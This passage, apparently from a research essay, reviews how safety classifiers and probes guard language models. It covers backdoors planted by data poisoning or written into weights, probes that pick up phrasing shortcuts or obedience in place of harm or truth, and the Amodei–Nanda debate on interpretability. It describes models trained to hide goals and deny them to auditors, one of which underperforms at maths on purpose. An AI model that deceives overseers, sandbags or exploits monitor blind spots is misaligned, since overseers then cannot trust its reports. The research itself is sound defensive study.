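Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. In the attacks that Kaneko studies, the model gets information about this rule only from the labels on the poisoned examples. If the backdoor then works on triggers that were not in the training data, the model must have learned the rule from those labels. Anyone with as many labeled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker cannot plant it by poisoning.

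The argument also limits how wrong the defender's copy of the rule can be. If the defender repeats the attacker's training on fresh examples, the expected error is:

error = share of triggers × rate at which the backdoor misses them + share of other inputs × rate at which it fires by mistake

In one of Kaneko's tests, half the inputs were triggers. A backdoor in Google's Gemma 2 missed 8% of them and fired on 4% of the other inputs, so its expected error is 6%. Kaneko's defender used a slightly different method, training a copy of the original model to detect triggers, and was wrong 7% of the time.

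Kaneko ran such tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In the table, the attacker's accuracy measures how well the backdoor fires on triggers and not on other inputs, and the defender's measures how well the defender identifies triggers. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Both sides had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers for the attacker.

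| Rule behind the backdoor | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a list, at a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers in a list, combined with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Published attack based on sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Published attack based on writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Published attack based on patterns of words | 90% | 88% |

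Both rules about numbers were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor. Neither the defender nor the attacker succeeded with the rule that combined all 16 numbers. The models memorized most of that rule's training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

The proof assumes that the defender already has representative, correctly labeled examples of triggers. Kaneko suggests that these might come from red-teaming or an investigation after an attack, and accepts that white-box access does not automatically supply them. In another test, the defender started without such examples and used a published search method to look for likely triggers in the backdoored model. When the trigger was one or two pieces of text, the defender needed no more examples than when the attacker's own rule supplied the labels. When the trigger required ten pieces of text together, most runs failed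 even with 10,000 examples.

That search also relied on knowing which response the trigger produced. A defender examining a safety classifier could guess that an attacker wants the verdict "harmless", but the classifier gives that verdict to nearly all ordinary traffic, so the verdict alone would not identify the triggers.

The two proofs are compatible because the attackers have different powers. The trainer in the bank example controls the random numbers or the network itself, while Kaneko's attacker controls only labeled examples. A company that buys a finished classifier is therefore more exposed than one that trains its own on examples from a contractor, as Anthropic did with some of the harmless questions for its first Constitutional Classifiers. Buyers of language models have little reason to be reassured that the white-box proof concerns small networks. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns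 and colleagues, who wrote a backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, so that people without the secret could not set it off.

### What an honestly trained probe responds to

Both proofs concern somebody who wants the mechanism to fail. The engineers who build most safety classifiers want them to work, and the open question is what the classifiers learned to respond to during training.

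Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for harmful requests detect harm or only the way people phrase harmful requests. They trained each probe on one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, depending on the model and the training data.

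The team then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same phrasing. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responded to harm should have classified the new versions as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests to move away from the original phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. They also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of another set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

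The models probably contained the information the probes needed. When Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The probes had learned an easier way to score well on their training data.

These small probes were trained on at most 500 examples from each collection, and the harmless examples were phrased quite differently from the harmful ones. Anthropic's constitution covers allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as recipes for mustard, and training on these should make phrasing less useful as a shortcut. Anthropic would have to run a similar test on its own probe to learn how much less, because nobody can tell from the training procedure alone.

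*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same type of problem in a larger study, though the effect was smaller. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Some collections were entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained probes on all but one collection, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. With Llama 3.1, the chance that a probe scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one was 99.6% in an ordinary test and 91.2% on collections left out of its training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

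Fomin also looked inside the mechanism, using nameable features from a sparse autoencoder. Of the 50 features that mattered most to a probe trained on them, 14 were important largely because of a particular collection. Deleting all 14 changed the result by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop. Fomin had found suspicious parts of the mechanism but had not established why it failed.

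Engineers can also improve a probe without learning what it reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each user message with a short instruction to classify it, and had the probe read the model's activations at that point. With Llama 3.1, asking for "malicious" or "benign" improved the probe's ranking of unfamiliar prompts by 3.8 points, and asking for "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, improved it by 3.6. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean made almost no difference. Naming the real categories did help the probe catch more attacks when the team allowed very few false alarms. David and Fomin say their results do not show that the probe reads harmfulness.

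### Obedience mistaken for truth

Some probes are meant to detect when the guarded model lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier lie-detection probes were tracking obedience rather than honesty. Developers train models to be honest, so a false statement usually breaks the model's instructions as well. A probe trained on such examples could learn to recognize either the lie or the disobedience.

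To separate the two, the team gave a model a sum and a formatting instruction, such as putting the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer that ignored the instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. On Llama 3.3, all but one of the earlier probes ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one only 3% to 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These probes generally rated the answer that followed the instruction as the true one. The exception did well here but got every comparison backwards in another test.

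Finding the problem allowed von Klinski and colleagues to correct it. They trained a simple linear probe on data that included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, so obedience and truth no longer went together. This probe was right every time on the test of obedience and on two similar tests, and 97.6% of the time when the model played characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther.

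The researchers based this repair on a specific idea of what the probe was doing wrong, rather than just retraining it and hoping for a better score. They got the idea by reasoning about the training data and confirmed it by changing the inputs, without having to interpret individual weights. But this method finds only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for. With another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests almost perfectly and still ranked true answers above false ones only 17% of the time when the model was playing a character. The researchers do not know what else was misleading that probe.

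### Evidence that probes can go beyond the words

Other results suggest that probes can pick up more than surface patterns. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that the pairs of honest and deceptive instructions used to train some probes capture deceptive intent more than particular content. But the best instructions vary with the type of deception, so the paper recommends choosing a probe for each threat instead of looking for one that detects every type.

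In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could detect lies when the wording gave no clue. They used language models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked two such models about a goal that only one of them had, and both denied having it in identical words. The probe, trained on about 153,000 other conversations, distinguished the lies from the honest denials with a score of 99.5%, where 50% would be chance. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

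The two models were trained differently, so the probe could have picked up a difference unrelated to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also compared a single model's denials of its real goal with its denials of goals it did not have. Across eight models, the probe scored above 90% on five, between 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on one. It would be hard to explain both sets of results with one superficial cue.

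However, the probe was not clearly better than a simpler method, in which Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median score across the eight models was 91.3% for the simpler method and 90.8% for the probe.

One of the eight models had learned to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to customers on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would have missed the goal, even with full access to the activations.

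They offer a similar explanation for the model that scored 63%, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of this behavior. Their explanation is plausible, and they give other evidence for it. But if a low score can mean either that the probe failed or that the model did not believe it was lying, judging the probe requires an independent way to establish what the model believes.

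### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it could do for AI what an MRI scanner does for medicine. He wrote that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but that if they could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". He said he would bet strongly on reliable scans within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027.

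Amodei was optimistic because of recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, each corresponding to a concept that people could often name. Researchers had also traced some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". In an exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. But Amodei also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features cover at most about 3% of them.

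Soon afterwards, Neel Nanda (2025) took a more skeptical view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He had once accepted the common argument for relying on interpretability, that a deceptive AI can easily fake good behavior but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He came to think that people who argue this way are stricter about the flaws of behavioral tests than about equally serious flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, networks store many concepts on top of one another, and researchers who find no sign of deception cannot easily show that they haven't missed it.

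Nanda doubts that any current approach will produce highly reliable safeguards against AI far more intelligent than people. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability to be one of several defenses, because it may catch what other methods miss. He is unsure of his forecast, since large numbers of advanced AI systems doing the research could change what is possible.

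Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda added a note to his essay acknowledging that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path. They disagree mainly about whether people can understand a network completely enough to rule out a failure. Partial understanding is enough to find some jailbreaks by looking inside a network, but blocking all of them requires knowing that nothing important is missing.

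The linear probe described earlier shows how demanding this is. Suppose researchers could explain most of the probe's weighted sum and prove that the unexplained remainder never changes the total by more than 0.5. They would then know that the probe flags every exchange whose explained part is more than 0.5 above the threshold, whatever the attacker does. Without such a limit, explaining 99% of the weights would guarantee nothing, because an attacker could search for inputs that use the other 1% to keep the total below the threshold.

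Nanda's research has since moved away from complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk for the research organization FAR.AI, he said his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now favored work it could check against concrete safety tasks on current models. One reason was a project at Anthropic in which a simple method of adjusting activations had worked better than more complex ones. Nanda also recommends probes, which can work without anyone understanding how. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

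Newer results on nameable features are mixed. In Fomin's tests on unfamiliar collections of prompts, a probe that used such features did worse than an ordinary probe on Llama 3.1 (84% against 91% accuracy) but better on Gemma 3 (76% against 68%). The Gemma 3 result gives some hope that developers will not always have to give up accuracy for readability, but neither probe was accurate enough to serve as a last barrier.

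Access to a system's internals can be useful long before anyone can explain them. In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that outside reviewers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Reviewers with similar access to a safety probe could see how much its score changes when they reword a request, not only whether the system blocked it. They could also retrain the probe without one source of examples and test it on that source, as Fomin did, or retrain it using random numbers they chose themselves.
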